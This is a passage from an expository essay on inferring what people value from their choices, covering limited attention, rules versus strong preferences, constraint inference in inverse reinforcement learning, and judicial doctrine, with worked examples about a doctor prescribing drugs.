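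New evidence affects a doctor who doubts the new drug differently from one who is unaware of it. Suppose a doubtful doctor gives the new drug a 1 per cent chance of being better than the old one, then reads a result that is 100 times as probable if the new drug is better than if it isn't. Bayes' rule raises her probability to about 50 per cent. A doctor who has never heard of the drug has no probability to update. How a doctor treats a patient who is allergic to the old drug could also reveal whether she is aware of the new one. If she dislikes the new drug, she might still prescribe it as the lesser evil, but if she is unaware of it, she can't.

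People can also know about an option but overlook a consideration that bears on it. Abaluck and Compiani observe that people who buy cars, houses or insurance often know only some of the facts about each product. A doctor may know both drugs but never think about what they cost the patient. Cost then has no effect on her choices, just as it would if she thought about it and didn't care. An observer who estimates a weight of zero for cost can't tell which is true without mentioning the price to her and seeing whether her prescriptions change.

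### Why a choice may not reveal a preference

Samuelson's inference from choice to preference assumes that the chooser considered every available option. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, give the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results. She picks the best item on that page, though she would have preferred one on the second. Her choice shows only that she prefers the item she picked to the others she looked at.

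If the observer knows nothing about which options the expert noticed, the expert's choices alone don't show what she prefers. She may have noticed only the option she picked each time, so any ranking of the options fits any record of choices. To learn about her preferences, the observer has to assume something about how people come to notice options.

### Noticing options at random

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that a person notices each option with its own fixed probability and then picks the best of those she has noticed. The options she notices are her *consideration set*. If n(x) is the probability of noticing option x, and she notices each option independently of the others, she chooses x with probability

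P(x) = n(x) × Π (1 − n(y))

The product runs over every available option y that she likes better than x. She chooses x only if she notices it and overlooks everything better.

Suppose a doctor prefers a new drug to an old one, and the old one to a third. She notices them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, and prescribes nothing if she notices none of them. The table shows how often she makes each choice from the full menu and after the hospital withdraws one drug.

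| Menu | New | Old | Third | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three drugs | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Without the new drug | – | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Without the old drug | 0.30 | – | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Without the third drug | 0.30 | 0.63 | – | 0.07 |

From the full menu, she prescribes the old drug more than twice as often as the new one. An observer using softmax with a β of 1 would conclude that she values the old drug 0.74 units more, although she prefers the new one.

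Withdrawing a drug reveals the mistake. Without the new drug, her use of the old one rises from 0.63 to 0.90. She used to prescribe the old drug only when she noticed it and overlooked the new one, but now she only has to notice it. Dividing 0.63 by 0.90 gives 0.7, the probability that she overlooked the new drug, so she notices it with probability 0.3. Withdrawing the old drug instead leaves her use of the new one at 0.30, because she already chose it whenever she noticed it. She must therefore prefer the new drug. Softmax predicts that withdrawing the old drug would raise her use of the new one to 0.81, because removing an option raises the probabilities of all the others in proportion.

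Manzini and Mariotti prove that their model is the only one in which removals have two properties. If removing one option affects another, removing the second doesn't affect the first, and the size of the effect doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. They also prove that choices reveal both the ranking and the probabilities of noticing. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) say in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* that this proof uses choices from every possible menu, which would mean over a thousand menus for ten drugs. If the observer assumes the model is correct, the full menu and the menus with one drug missing are enough, as in the table.

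When the records come from many doctors, a 0.3 probability of noticing the new drug could mean that every doctor thinks of it in three cases out of ten, or that three doctors in ten have heard of it and always think of it. A reminder on the prescribing screen would help in the first case and a leaflet in the second. The pooled records would look the same in both cases, so the health service would need to look at each doctor's record separately to choose between them.

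### Assuming less about attention

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume only that removing an option a person had overlooked doesn't change which other options she considers. They don't assume that people notice options at random, or that they notice each one independently. They call a pattern of attention with this property an *attention filter*. The property holds for someone who is unaware of an option and doesn't suspect that she is missing anything, for someone who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers, and for someone who weighs the effort of looking at each option against the likely benefit.

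Suppose a doctor picks drug A when A, B and C are available, but picks C when only A and C are available. If she had overlooked B, removing it would not have changed her choice, so she must have noticed it. Since she noticed B and still picked A, she prefers A to B.

Her opinion of C remains unknown. She may like C best and overlook it whenever B is available. Or she may like C least and overlook A when the menu contains only A and C. Both accounts fit all four choices, and Masatlioglu and colleagues accept a conclusion only if it holds in every account that fits.

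Even so, the method can correct an inference that looks safe. In one of their examples, a shopper prefers W to X, X to Y, and Y to Z, but she visits only the first aisle of a supermarket and buys the product she likes best there. The aisle holds two products. The shop puts Y and Z there whenever it has them, never puts X beside Z, and fills any remaining space with W. The shopper therefore buys Z when the shop has only X and Z, and never buys X while Z is in stock. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for judging what is better for people without modelling how they choose, and it would rank Z above X even though she prefers X.

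The shopper's other purchases show that this is wrong. With everything in stock, she buys Y. When Z sells out, X moves into the first aisle and she buys X instead, so she had noticed Z and preferred Y. When Y sells out too, she switches to W, so she had preferred X to Y. She therefore prefers X to Z.

All these inferences require a change in choice that someone with a single ranking and full attention wouldn't make. When someone's choices are perfectly consistent, the method reveals nothing, because she may have considered every option or only the ones she chose. The assumption about attention can also fail, since removing an overlooked product from a crowded shelf may make its neighbour easier to see.

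### Evidence from shoppers and insurance

Products rarely leave a market one at a time, but prices change often, and Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use price changes to infer which options people consider. Suppose everyone considers every insurance plan, and a dollar counts the same whichever plan it is spent on. If the price of plan A rises slightly, the people who switch to plan B are those who only just preferred A. If the price of B rises by the same amount instead, the people who switch to A are those who only just preferred B. For a very small price change, the two groups are the same size. This is the *symmetry* assumption, and it holds in most standard models of choice.

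Now suppose that most people keep last year's plan, their *default*, without looking at the others, but a price rise wakes some of them up. A rise in the default's price then sends people to a rival for two reasons, because the default is worse value and because more people are looking. A rise in the rival's price has only the first kind of effect. If μ is the probability that someone is awake, s the share of people who choose a plan, and p its price, with 0 for the default and j for the rival, then

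∂log μ / ∂p₀ = (∂s_j/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p_j) / s_j

Suppose a rival has 10 per cent of the market. A $10 rise in the default's price adds 0.5 percentage points to the rival's share, but a $10 rise in the rival's price adds only 0.3 points to the default's. The difference of 0.2 points is 2 per cent of the rival's share, so the rise in the default's price has increased the number of people awake by about 2 per cent. Working out how many were awake to begin with requires a further assumption, such as that everyone would wake up if the default became expensive enough.

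The method detects only inattention that responds to price. If people overlook a plan just as often whatever it costs, the responses stay symmetric. The method can also mistake other causes of asymmetry for inattention. For example, people who have looked at every plan might still resent a rise in their own plan's premium more than they welcome an equal cut in another plan's.

In a laboratory test, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl knew which options people could see. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and had them make 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection from ten goods at random prices, and more expensive goods were more likely to appear. The researchers then tried to infer the students' preferences and each good's chance of appearing from the choices alone.

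A standard model that assumed the students could see all ten goods gave price a weight of −0.054. The weight was −0.173 when the researchers used the goods each student actually saw, so the standard model made the students seem less than a third as sensitive to price as they were. The error arose because students often bought expensive goods that were often on the screen. The model with limited consideration gave a weight of −0.196 or −0.157, depending on the method of estimation. It also estimated the effect of price on a good's chance of appearing at 0.137 or 0.133, close to the true value of 0.15. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions about attention are right. But the researchers had programmed the screens to match those assumptions, and real inattention may follow a different pattern.

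They then studied Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme for older people. Their sample contained 79,286 people, each with about 12 plans to choose from, and 94 per cent kept their plan from the year before. People's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to the premium of their own plan as to the premiums of the others. The researchers estimated that only 15 per cent of people looked beyond their own plan in a given year, and that these people considered about seven plans.

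If everyone had considered every plan, their staying with their old plans would imply that getting used to a new one was as bad as losing $1,224. The estimate falls to $287 if they considered only some of the plans. If a policy automatically moved people to the cheapest plan and let them opt out, the first estimate implies that they would all return to their old plans, while the second implies that 96 per cent would stay, with an average benefit of $46 per person in the sample. Moving only the 24 per cent whose savings outweighed the burden of adjusting would benefit each person moved by about $479.

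These benefits come from a simulation because nobody had tried the policy. The simulation holds premiums fixed, though insurers would probably change them. Nobody knows which plans the people in the sample considered. The evidence for inattention is the asymmetry in how they responded to prices, which is real but could have other causes.

### Which mistakes about the options do most damage

If a robot that learns from people is wrong about what they could have chosen, it makes the same kind of mistake as the standard model of the Yale students. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), Freedman, Shah and Dragan describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because the flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

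In a simulation, each person demonstrated the best path they had considered across a grid with patches of lava. A robot used softmax and Bayes' rule to infer what the person valued, assuming either the true set of paths they had considered or a wrong one. *Regret* is how much worse the robot performed with the wrong set than with the true one. There were 24 trials for each kind of error.

| What the robot assumed | Best path among the person's options? | Average regret |
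|---|---|---|
| Too few options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many options | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The last kind of error produced about nine times as much regret on average as the next worst. Its median regret was zero, as it was for every other kind, so a few very bad cases account for the high average. In these cases, the person's choice is the best of a bad set of options but the worst in the set the robot assumes, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

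The same can happen with the doctor. Suppose she wants to keep costs down and knows of only two drugs, which cost 3 and 5 units, so she picks the one that costs 3. The observer doesn't know about the drug that costs 5 and wrongly thinks she also considered drugs costing 1 and 2. If each unit of cost changes her utility by 1 and β is 1, her choice favours the hypothesis that she likes expensive drugs by 7.4 to 1. If the observer used the correct menu, her choice would favour the hypothesis that she likes cheap drugs by the same odds.

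If the observer had assumed that she considered all four drugs, the odds that she prefers expensive drugs would have been only 1.3 to 1, because her rejection of the fourth drug is some evidence that she avoids high prices. For this reason, Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set of options. That makes the worst error less likely, but the observer in this example would still wrongly favour the conclusion that she prefers expensive drugs.

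Assuming that the expert considered a large set of options can also cause errors that matter. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot thought that she had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal. This extra path led to a regret of 0.67. An observer who is unsure what the expert considered can instead treat the expert's awareness as another unknown, as in the four hypotheses about the doctor.

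### Telling the doctor about the drug

After the expert prescribed the old drug five times, the observer's most likely explanation was that she was unaware of the new one, ahead of dislike and the rule. Withdrawing the new drug wouldn't help tell unawareness from the rule, since she never prescribes it under either hypothesis. The observer has to make her aware of the new drug.

Suppose the doctor reads a trial report on the new drug that a colleague gave her. The report contains no long-term safety data, so it gives a doctor with the rule no reason to change. Assume also that it doesn't change the mind of anyone who already knew about the drug. If she was unaware of the drug, she now has to form an opinion, and the observer assumes she is equally likely to favour or dislike it. She would prescribe it with probability 0.881 if she favours it and 0.119 if she dislikes it, which average 0.5.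 The observer then updates on her next prescription as before.

| Hypothesis | Before the report | P(new drug) after it | If she prescribes the new drug | If she prescribes the old drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already favoured it | about 0 | 0.881 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Already disliked it | 0.346 | 0.119 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Has a rule against it | 0.218 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Was unaware of it | 0.436 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.29 |

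If she prescribes the new drug, the observer can be fairly confident that she hadn't known about it. If she prescribes the old drug, the odds that she was unaware of the new one, rather than following the rule, fall from 2:1 to 1:1. Her earlier prescriptions couldn't change these odds.

The result depends on what the observer expects of a newly informed doctor. If only one in five such doctors would favour the drug, a prescription for it would raise the probability of earlier unawareness to 0.74 instead of 0.84. The health service could improve this assumption by checking how other doctors reacted to the report.

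Once she has read the report and decided that she dislikes the drug, she prescribes just like a doctor who had disliked it all along, so we can't tell from further prescriptions whether she knew about the drug before reading the report. This no longer matters for the leaflet, since she now knows about the drug either way.

### When a new possibility comes into view

The doctor's beliefs about other things may also change when she becomes aware of something new. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities she already has in mind. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule under which the old possibilities lose some probability to the new one, but the ratios between their probabilities stay the same.

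Suppose a doctor thinks the old drug has a 0.75 probability of curing a patient and a 0.25 probability of doing nothing. She then learns that it can also cause liver damage and gives this a probability of 0.2. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other two probabilities shrink to 0.6 and 0.2, so a cure is still three times as likely as no effect. The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If a test later showed that this patient was safe from liver damage, ordinary updating would take her back to 0.75 and 0.25. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

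In this example, the doctor already knew of both the drug and the harm, and discovered only that the drug could cause the harm. *Reverse Bayesianism* distinguishes such links from new options and new outcomes, which add to the things she can think about. When she discovers a link, she gives some probability to an event that previously had none. Karni and Vierø (2013) show in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* that the updating rule doesn't require people to maximise expected utility, as long as they choose in line with a single set of probabilities.

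An observer who doesn't know what the doctor has learned can mistake her change in behaviour for a change of preference. Suppose she values a cure at 10 units, no effect at 0 and liver damage at −10, and an alternative treatment is certain to be worth 6. The old drug's expected value was 7.5 before the discovery and is 4 after it. With a β of 1, she goes from prescribing it 82 per cent of the time to 12 per cent. She values every outcome as she did before, but an observer who still thinks that the drug either works or does nothing might conclude that she cares less about curing people or has become more afraid of failure.

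Karni and Vierø assume, in their axiom of *invariant risk preferences*, that becoming aware of new things doesn't change how a person ranks gambles with known probabilities. An observer could therefore ask the doctor to choose between treatments with stated chances of a cure, before and after she learns about the liver damage. If her answers stay the same, the change in her prescriptions probably comes from her beliefs. If they change, either her preferences have changed or she is considering something the question left out.

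The rule about relative probabilities is harder to apply to the trial report, because a report that introduces the doctor to a new drug usually contains evidence about the old one too. If it shows that the old drug cures fewer patients than she thought, the odds of a cure versus no effect should change. An observer would have to know what she read to separate the effect of this evidence from the effect of becoming aware of the new drug.

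People may also suspect that they are missing something. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who assign a probability and a value to discovering outcomes they can't yet imagine. A doctor who expects unpleasant surprises from any recent drug may stay with the old one. An observer might infer from her prescriptions that she disliked the new drug's known side effects, when she was worried about effects that nobody had described.

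## Telling a principle from a strong preference

A doctor who knows about the new drug but never prescribes it may have a rule against it, or she may just dislike it very much. A principle removes an action from her options, so the action's probability is exactly zero, whereas a preference only lowers the action's value, so the probability may be tiny but never zero. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) makes the same distinction between hard constraints, which an agent must never break, and soft constraints, which carry a numerical penalty that the agent tries to keep low.

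The distinction matters in practice to the health service because a large enough bonus for prescribing the new drug could persuade a doctor who dislikes it, but no bonus would persuade a doctor whose rule excludes it.

### When a penalty looks like a rule

Let g be how much better the new drug would be than the best alternative if the doctor had nothing against it, and let k be the penalty she subtracts because she dislikes it. Under softmax, her probability of prescribing it is at most

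P(new) ≤ exp(−β × (k − g))

because the sum in the denominator includes the best alternative. The odds between any two of the other drugs depend only on their own values, so they are the same whether she has a rule or a penalty. The two hypotheses disagree only about how often she prescribes the new drug.

Now suppose that g never exceeds some maximum, G, among the patients she sees. Over N patients, the probability that she prescribes the new drug even once is at most N × exp(−β × (k − G)). This is no more than a small number ε whenever

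k ≥ G + (1/β) × log(N / ε)

For any number of patients, a large enough penalty produces nearly the same record as a rule. If β is 1 and G is 2, a doctor with a penalty of 13.5 units has at least a 99 per cent chance of treating a thousand patients without prescribing the new drug, and a doctor with a rule is certain to do so. A thousand prescriptions of other drugs would therefore change the observer's odds between the rule and this penalty by only about 1 per cent.

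Watching more patients of the same kind is a slow way to tell a rule from a strong preference. Ten times as many patients would raise the smallest penalty that could be mistaken for a rule by only 2.3 units. The same number of patients would raise it just as much if the new drug were 2.3 units more valuable to them. Once g is larger than k, the two doctors behave quite differently. If the new drug were 16 units better than the only alternative, the doctor with a penalty of 13.5 would prescribe it 92 per cent of the time, while the doctor with the rule would never prescribe it.

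Doctors sometimes break their own rules by accident, so the observer can assume that a doctor with a rule breaks it 1 per cent of the time. These accidents should be about equally common whatever the stakes, whereas a doctor with a penalty prescribes the new drug more often as the stakes rise. If such a doctor prescribed it to 1 per cent of ordinary patients, they would prescribe it to 35 per cent of patients for whom it was worth 4 units more. If a rule has an exception, such as "unless the patient would otherwise die", the observer should expect prescriptions to jump suddenly where the exception begins.

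### A patient who needs the new drug

After prescribing the old drug five times, the doctor sees a patient with weak kidneys, which the old drug could damage. This raises the new drug's value relative to the old one by 4 units. Even a doctor who dislikes the new drug would now favour it by 2 units, but this doctor prescribes the old one again.

| Hypothesis | After five prescriptions | P(old drug) for this patient | After this prescription |
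|---|---|---|---|
| Aware, favours the new drug | about 0 | 0.002 | about 0 |
| Aware, dislikes it | 0.346 | 0.119 | 0.06 |
| Has a rule against it | 0.218 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Unaware of it | 0.436 | 1 | 0.63 |

This one prescription is as strong evidence against dislike as about seventeen ordinary ones. But unawareness is still exactly twice as probable as the rule, because higher stakes don't affect a doctor who is unaware or one who follows the rule.

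The result also depends on how strong a dislike of the new drug the observer has allowed for. A doctor who normally puts the new drug 6 units below the old one would still prescribe the old drug to this patient 88 per cent of the time. If the observer's hypotheses included a dislike this strong, its probability would barely fall, and the probability of a rule would rise much less. The observer must also be sure that the doctor knew about the patient's kidneys. If she hadn't seen the test results, this was an ordinary prescription, and the observer would learn almost nothing new from it.

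High-stakes patients are rare, and it would be unethical to create one for an experiment. While the observer waits for them, the doctor may become more or less attached to her rule. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes experiments in which people faced 13 moral dilemmas and chose between following a rule and weighing costs against benefits. About half chose each option in the first dilemma. In one condition, weighing costs and benefits tended to turn out well, and in the other, following the rules did. People's choices changed more when weighing costs and benefits turned out well, perhaps because that is a single method to learn, while each dilemma involved different rules. If doctors learn in this way too, an observer who combines prescriptions from several years may be mixing choices a doctor made while she held a rule with choices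 she made after giving it up.

### Looking for what the expert never does

Computer scientists infer rules from actions that an expert would be expected to take but never does. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a reward function and use it to predict the paths an expert would take without constraints. Each path has a probability proportional to exp(β × R), where R is its total reward. They then look for the constraint that best explains why some of these paths are missing from the expert's observed behavior.

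Suppose a constraint removes paths that the model expected with a total probability of m, and the expert took none of them. The remaining paths share the probability that this frees, so each becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely. With N demonstrations, the likelihood rises by a factor of

[1 / (1 − m)]^N

The best single constraint is therefore the one that removes the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything the expert did.

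Suppose a model based on distance predicts that a cyclist will ride through a park on 60 per cent of her trips, along a road on 30 per cent and beside a canal on 10 per cent. She takes the road on all ten observed trips.

| Assumed rule | P(road) on one trip | P(road) on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.000006 |
| No canal | 0.33 | 0.00002 |
| No park | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

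Forbidding something the cyclist never does can only raise the likelihood, so the set of rules that fits best forbids everything she hasn't done. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stop when the next improvement would be below a chosen threshold. They average the improvement over demonstrations, which gives −log(1 − m). This is 0.92 for the park and then 0.29 for the canal. Both exceed the threshold of 0.1 used in their examples, so the method would forbid both routes. Because the improvement is an average, the method would have forbidden both after a single trip.

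A full Bayesian would be more cautious. If the observer gives each ban an independent prior probability of 0.05, then after one trip along the road the probability of a ban is 0.12 for the park and 0.06 for the canal. After ten such trips, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.48. The absence of canal trips is still weak evidence of a ban because the cyclist was unlikely to go that way anyway.

Scobee and Sastry's simulations show both problems. In a grid of 81 squares, their method found several kinds of constraints from 100 simulated paths. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was in the opposite direction and agents would hardly ever have made that move even without the ban. False constraints became more common with fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold.

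They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from walks across the same space when it was empty. The method correctly predicted an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three squares elsewhere.

### What the method assumes about the reward

The obstacle test worked partly because the researchers could learn what people wanted before the obstacle was there. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods infer the constraints and assume that the reward is known, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward and assumes that there are no constraints.

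If the assumed reward is wrong, the method can mistake a preference for a rule. For example, the cyclist may avoid the park because she is afraid of dogs. If the assumed reward depends only on distance, the method attributes her avoidance to a ban. The observer could test this by watching what she does when roadworks make the road much longer. A long enough detour would outweigh her fear, but she would still avoid the park if she were following a ban.

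An observer could sometimes learn the doctor's preferences from choices that her supposed rule doesn't cover. For example, her prescriptions of older drugs would show how she weighs benefits against side effects. If those preferences implied that she would give the new drug to 40 per cent of her patients, the chance that she would give it to none of the next ten would be 0.6 per cent. But giving it to none of them would be evidence for a rule only if the new drug had no other feature that she disliked, such as its novelty.

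Even if the reward is right, a constraint is not necessarily a principle. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than its engine allows. Their method treats the legal limit and the physical one alike. It would also treat a cyclist who doesn't know about the path through the park the same as one who has promised never to use it.

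The original method needs demonstrations that never break the rule, because a single breach rules out the constraint. It also assumes that actions have certain outcomes, or that chance makes little difference to behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to uncertain outcomes and estimates how much risk of breaking the constraint the expert will accept. A doctor can never be certain that a treatment won't cause harm, so her rule is more likely to limit risk than to forbid it entirely.

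*Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar) infers a probability for each possible set of constraints, as in the cyclist's example, instead of choosing one set. Its method can also learn from incomplete paths and from experts who make mistakes. For large problems, *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) infers constraints in one part of the environment at a time and then combines them.

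Other methods collect different data. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask people to rank groups of demonstrations and use the rankings to estimate how serious each kind of violation is, which is its penalty in the terms used here. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that keeps a posterior over the unknown constraint and requests the expert demonstrations that should be most informative about it. For the cyclist, that might mean asking her to ride somewhere that is easy to reach only through the park.

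### Experts with different tastes

Comparing experts can also help separate rules from preferences. If a driver in a hurry and a driver who enjoys the scenery both stay below the same speed, their different tastes are unlikely to be the reason. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) use this idea to infer the rules that all the experts share along with the preferences that differ between them.

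The method assumes a certain number of expert types. It estimates the probability that each path came from each type, adjusts each type's preferences to fit its likely paths, and repeats. It also considers every square that nobody visited and forbids the one whose exclusion most improves the fit across all types. It stops adding constraints when the improvement becomes too small. The result is one best-fitting set of rules and preferences, with no posterior over the alternatives.

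In a simulated grid, one type of expert loved grass and the other loved rocks, and neither could enter water. The method learned both preferences from ten paths of each type, mixed together without labels. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked ordinary squares that neither type had reason to visit. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the method will mark squares as forbidden that the experts merely disliked.

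The average error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Separating experts into types seems to explain little of this improvement. Over 50 runs, a version that assumed a single type had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.023 for the version with two types, and the error of each version varied between runs by more than this difference. Learning the reward instead of assuming it may have mattered more.

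Besides forbidding the water, the method gave it a negative weight for both types, which represents a dislike. Once all the water is forbidden, that weight has no effect on any path, so the data can't show whether it is right. Comparing experts also doesn't help tell a principle from a preference if they all dislike the same thing. For example, a whole hospital may avoid a drug because of a rule or because everyone there trained under the same sceptical professor.

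### How far a rule extends

An observer who is confident that the doctor has a rule still has to work out what it covers. The rule may only forbid her from starting patients on drugs that lack long-term safety data. Or it may require that none of her patients take such drugs, in which case she would also stop prescriptions that other doctors had begun. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *Rational rules*, calls the narrower kind *act-based*, because it forbids bringing about an outcome but not allowing it to happen.

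Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain how people could infer a rule's scope using the *size principle*. When several hypotheses fit the examples, the one that covers the fewest possibilities makes each example most probable. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a friend who picks a die with 6 to 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting less than 6. Any of the dice could do this, but the six-sided die gives each of those numbers a probability of 1/6, and the ten-sided die only 1/10. If the friend was equally likely to pick each size, the probability that she picked the six-sided die is 83 per cent.

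Suppose the observer hears the doctor reprimand trainees. Under the wide rule, a trainee can do wrong by starting a patient on an untested drug or by failing to stop one, and the two are equally common. Under the narrow rule, only starting is wrong. A reprimand is therefore certain to be for starting under the narrow rule, but has a probability of 1/2 of being for starting under the wide one. If the observer thought the rules equally likely at first and hears three reprimands, all for starting, the odds in favour of the narrow rule are 8 to 1. A single reprimand for failing to stop a drug would rule out the narrow rule.

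People seem to reach this conclusion faster than the size principle alone suggests. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the 2016 study inferred that a rule was act-based from only one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. In the doctor's case, one reprimand gives odds of only 2 to 1. Some researchers would explain the difference by an innate bias towards act-based rules. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned many rules, most of them act-based, and expect the next one to be similar. If nine in ten of the rules someone knows are act-based, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and one example raises them to 18 to 1. The arithmetic is the same if the prior is innate, so adults' quick learning doesn't show where the prior came from.

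May thinks the theory needs to say more about wide rules, which are common. People often wrong each other by what they fail to do, such as leaving debts unpaid or forgetting a birthday. He also points out that most of the evidence in Nichols's account comes from what parents and society say is wrong. Children may learn rules this way, but that doesn't explain how adults come to question them. The doctor may have adopted her rule after a patient was harmed, and its scope may then depend more on what happened to that patient than on anything she was told.

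The size principle also depends on how the observer gets the examples. If the observer asked only about trainees who had started an untested drug, every example would be about starting a drug whichever rule was true, so the odds would not change. The principle favours a narrow ban when the examples are violations, but a wide one when they are permitted behaviour. The cyclist's ten trips along the road, for example, were most probable if every other route was banned. An observer who treats a doctor's prescriptions like her reprimands will therefore get the scope of her rule wrong.

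### Law and policy on the Supreme Court

Judges are a hard test for these ideas because the law often supports the result they would have wanted anyway. A US Supreme Court justice who votes to protect a protester's speech may believe that the Constitution requires it, or may agree with the protester. In *Does Legal Doctrine Matter?*, Bailey and Maltzman (2008) tried to separate these motives by comparing justices with presidents and members of Congress, who also take positions on the Court's cases but are not bound by legal doctrine.

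The politicians' positions show how people with different policy preferences view a case. The researchers placed politicians and justices on the same scale from liberal to conservative, then checked whether the justices departed from what their place on the scale predicted when a legal doctrine was involved. In simplified form, the model for a justice is

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = policy preference + legal weight × doctrine

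where doctrine is 1 if the doctrine supports a "yes", −1 if it supports a "no", and 0 if it doesn't apply. For politicians, the legal weight is zero. Suppose a senator and a justice usually agree, but in cases that would require overturning a precedent, the senator says yes 80 per cent of the time and the justice 50 per cent. The model attributes the whole gap, 1.4 on the log scale, to the justice's respect for precedent.

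Bailey and Maltzman studied three doctrines: following precedent, deferring to elected politicians, and reading the constitution's protection of speech strictly. They found considerable evidence that these doctrines affected votes and that their influence varied by justice. They later corrected the paper and extended the analysis in their book *The Constrained Court*. In *Data page (Chp3 Constrained 2011)*, Bailey and Maltzman (2009) note that justices' estimated policy positions are very similar whether or not the model controls for legal factors. Doctrine may therefore change how a justice votes in particular cases without much changing the justice's estimated policy position.

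The comparison depends on politicians responding only to policy. But a senator may also care about the law, or may take a position to please voters. Politicians also choose which cases to comment on, unlike bail judges, who often get their cases at random. If a senator speaks only about cases that matter to her supporters, she may seem more extreme than she is, and the method could then mistake a justice's moderation for respect for the law.

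Other political scientists doubt that following the law shows any commitment to it. A trial judge may follow precedent because a higher court would otherwise reverse the decision and impose a result the judge likes less. No higher court can reverse the Supreme Court, but a justice might still uphold precedents in the hope that later justices will uphold hers. Her votes would then seem to give weight to the law even if she cared only about policy.

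Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, who argue that justices mostly vote according to their policy preferences, tested the influence of precedent on justices who had dissented when the Court set it, since those who agreed with it would probably follow it anyway. The dissenters rarely changed their votes in later cases. This is compatible with Bailey and Maltzman's result, because a modest legal weight could change the votes of justices who were nearly undecided but would seldom change the vote of someone who had objected strongly enough to dissent.

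A legal weight of this kind is a penalty, because a large enough policy preference can outweigh it. Bartels (2009) comes closer to the definition of a principle by describing legal doctrine as restricting the range of viable alternatives. If doctrine works this way, it should reduce the influence of a justice's politics on the vote. Bartels found that it did in free-speech cases where doctrine requires the strictest review of a government restriction, but that justices voted largely along ideological lines where it requires less strict review. A large penalty, however, would also make liberal and conservative justices vote alike. If the restriction's policy benefits are worth 1 unit to one justice and 3 to another, and each subtracts a penalty of 10 for upholding it, then with a β of 1 both will vote to strike it down more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

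## When the expert's errors are unknown

Every inference so far has relied on an assumption about how the doctor's aims lead to her actions. The observer usually assumed softmax, which treats her mistakes as random. But people also make systematic mistakes. A doctor may put off an awkward conversation until it is too late to help, or avoid a drug for years because one patient reacted badly to it. If the observer doesn't know which mistakes she makes, he has to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it from the same prescriptions.

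Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this as a problem with two unknowns. One is the reward function R, which represents what the expert wants. The other is the *planner* p, the whole procedure, biases included, that turns a reward function into behaviour. Together they produce the expert's *policy* π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

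p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows the doctor's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, so watching her for longer can't help. Watching her in a new environment can't help either. It did help to distinguish the doctor who cares about health from the one who likes to treat, because the observer knew how both doctors planned.

### Any aim fits any behaviour

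For any reward function and any policy π, some planner maps the reward function to π. One such planner outputs π for every reward function, which proves the claim.

A Bayesian may reply that such a planner is wildly improbable. That is surely right, but the observer didn't learn it from the doctor's behaviour. The probability of a policy under a given reward function is an average over planners:

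P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The observer can't compute the posterior without P(p), a prior over planners. Every pair of planner and preferences that fits the policy predicts it perfectly, so observing the policy doesn't change the prior odds between any two such pairs.

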